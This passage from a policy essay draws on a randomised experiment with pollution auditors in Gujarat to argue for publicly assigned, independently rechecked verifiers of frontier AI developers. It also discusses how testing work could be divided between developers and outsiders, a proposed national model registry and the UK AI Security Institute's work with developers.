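Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the false reports more than the auditors' skill or character did.

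The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory from the median to roughly the 42nd percentile. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator later adopted random assignment for the whole state.

This is the best available evidence about who should choose and pay an auditor, because the economists randomly chose which factories got the new system. It can't show how much each change contributed, since they introduced most of the changes together. Assigning auditors at random might have had less effect without repeat measurements.

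Governments could apply most of this design to AI. A public office could collect a fee from each developer, assign licensed verifiers at random and have a second team rerun a sample of their tests. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a verifier could guess that it would be assigned to the same company again soon. It would still gain little from pleasing that company, which could neither rehire nor dismiss it.

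The more important difference is that auditors in Gujarat could compare a physical quantity with a legal limit. An honest auditor in Illinois would have no such limit, because the law there has the auditor check a developer mainly against the developer's own framework. Better incentives would therefore produce truthful reports, but mainly about whether the developer followed that framework.

### Dividing the work with developers

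Arguments about whether developers or outsiders should "build the instruments" often treat several jobs as one.

| Job | What developers contribute | What can go wrong if they control it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Early warning of new dangers | They choose tasks that suit their models |
| Supplying models and data | Things nobody else has | They leave out awkward material |
| Running the test | Early access and computing power | They make little effort to find dangerous abilities |
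| Revising the test | Early signs that it is outdated | They weaken it when it becomes inconvenient |

Supplying information is the only job that has to belong to developers. OpenAI had to provide its agents' transcripts, for instance, but it did not have to decide which questions METR could investigate. The argument from developers' technical knowledge is mostly a reason to require them to share information.

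Hadfield's proposed national registry would give public officials some of the knowledge they need to design tests, without requiring developers to meet any particular standard. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and what data they had used, which tests they had run, and what they knew about a model's abilities and risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying it, and the government could suspend a dangerous model's registration.

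The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out a plan to work with developers and others on practices for making and controlling frontier models. These practices could later inform formal standards, but the institute says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

There is a good case for starting this way. The institute wants to address risks that now arise while a company is still developing a model, and it cannot learn much about them without the company's help. It also has no product to sell and, unlike many legislators, has enough experience to recognise a poor suggestion.

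The first draft may settle more than anyone intends. If a standards committee later starts from the agreed practices, developers will have shaped the text before the public sees it, much as international standards gave European drafters a lenient starting point. The AI Security Institute will also be negotiating with companies that can refuse to show it their next model, and it states on its website that it has a research agreement with one of them, Google DeepMind. Publishing the drafts and identifying who proposed each important change would let others see whether the developers' suggestions all pushed the text in one direction.

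A legal right of access would do more to put the two sides on equal terms. In November a House of Commons committee listed its absence among ten gaps in British AI policy, along with the lack of independent verification and weak protection for whistleblowers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also concludes that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide how much risk society should accept. The institute could then keep working with developers on how to measure a danger, while ministers decided how much of it to allow. At present, a developer could release a model even if the institute judged it unsafe.
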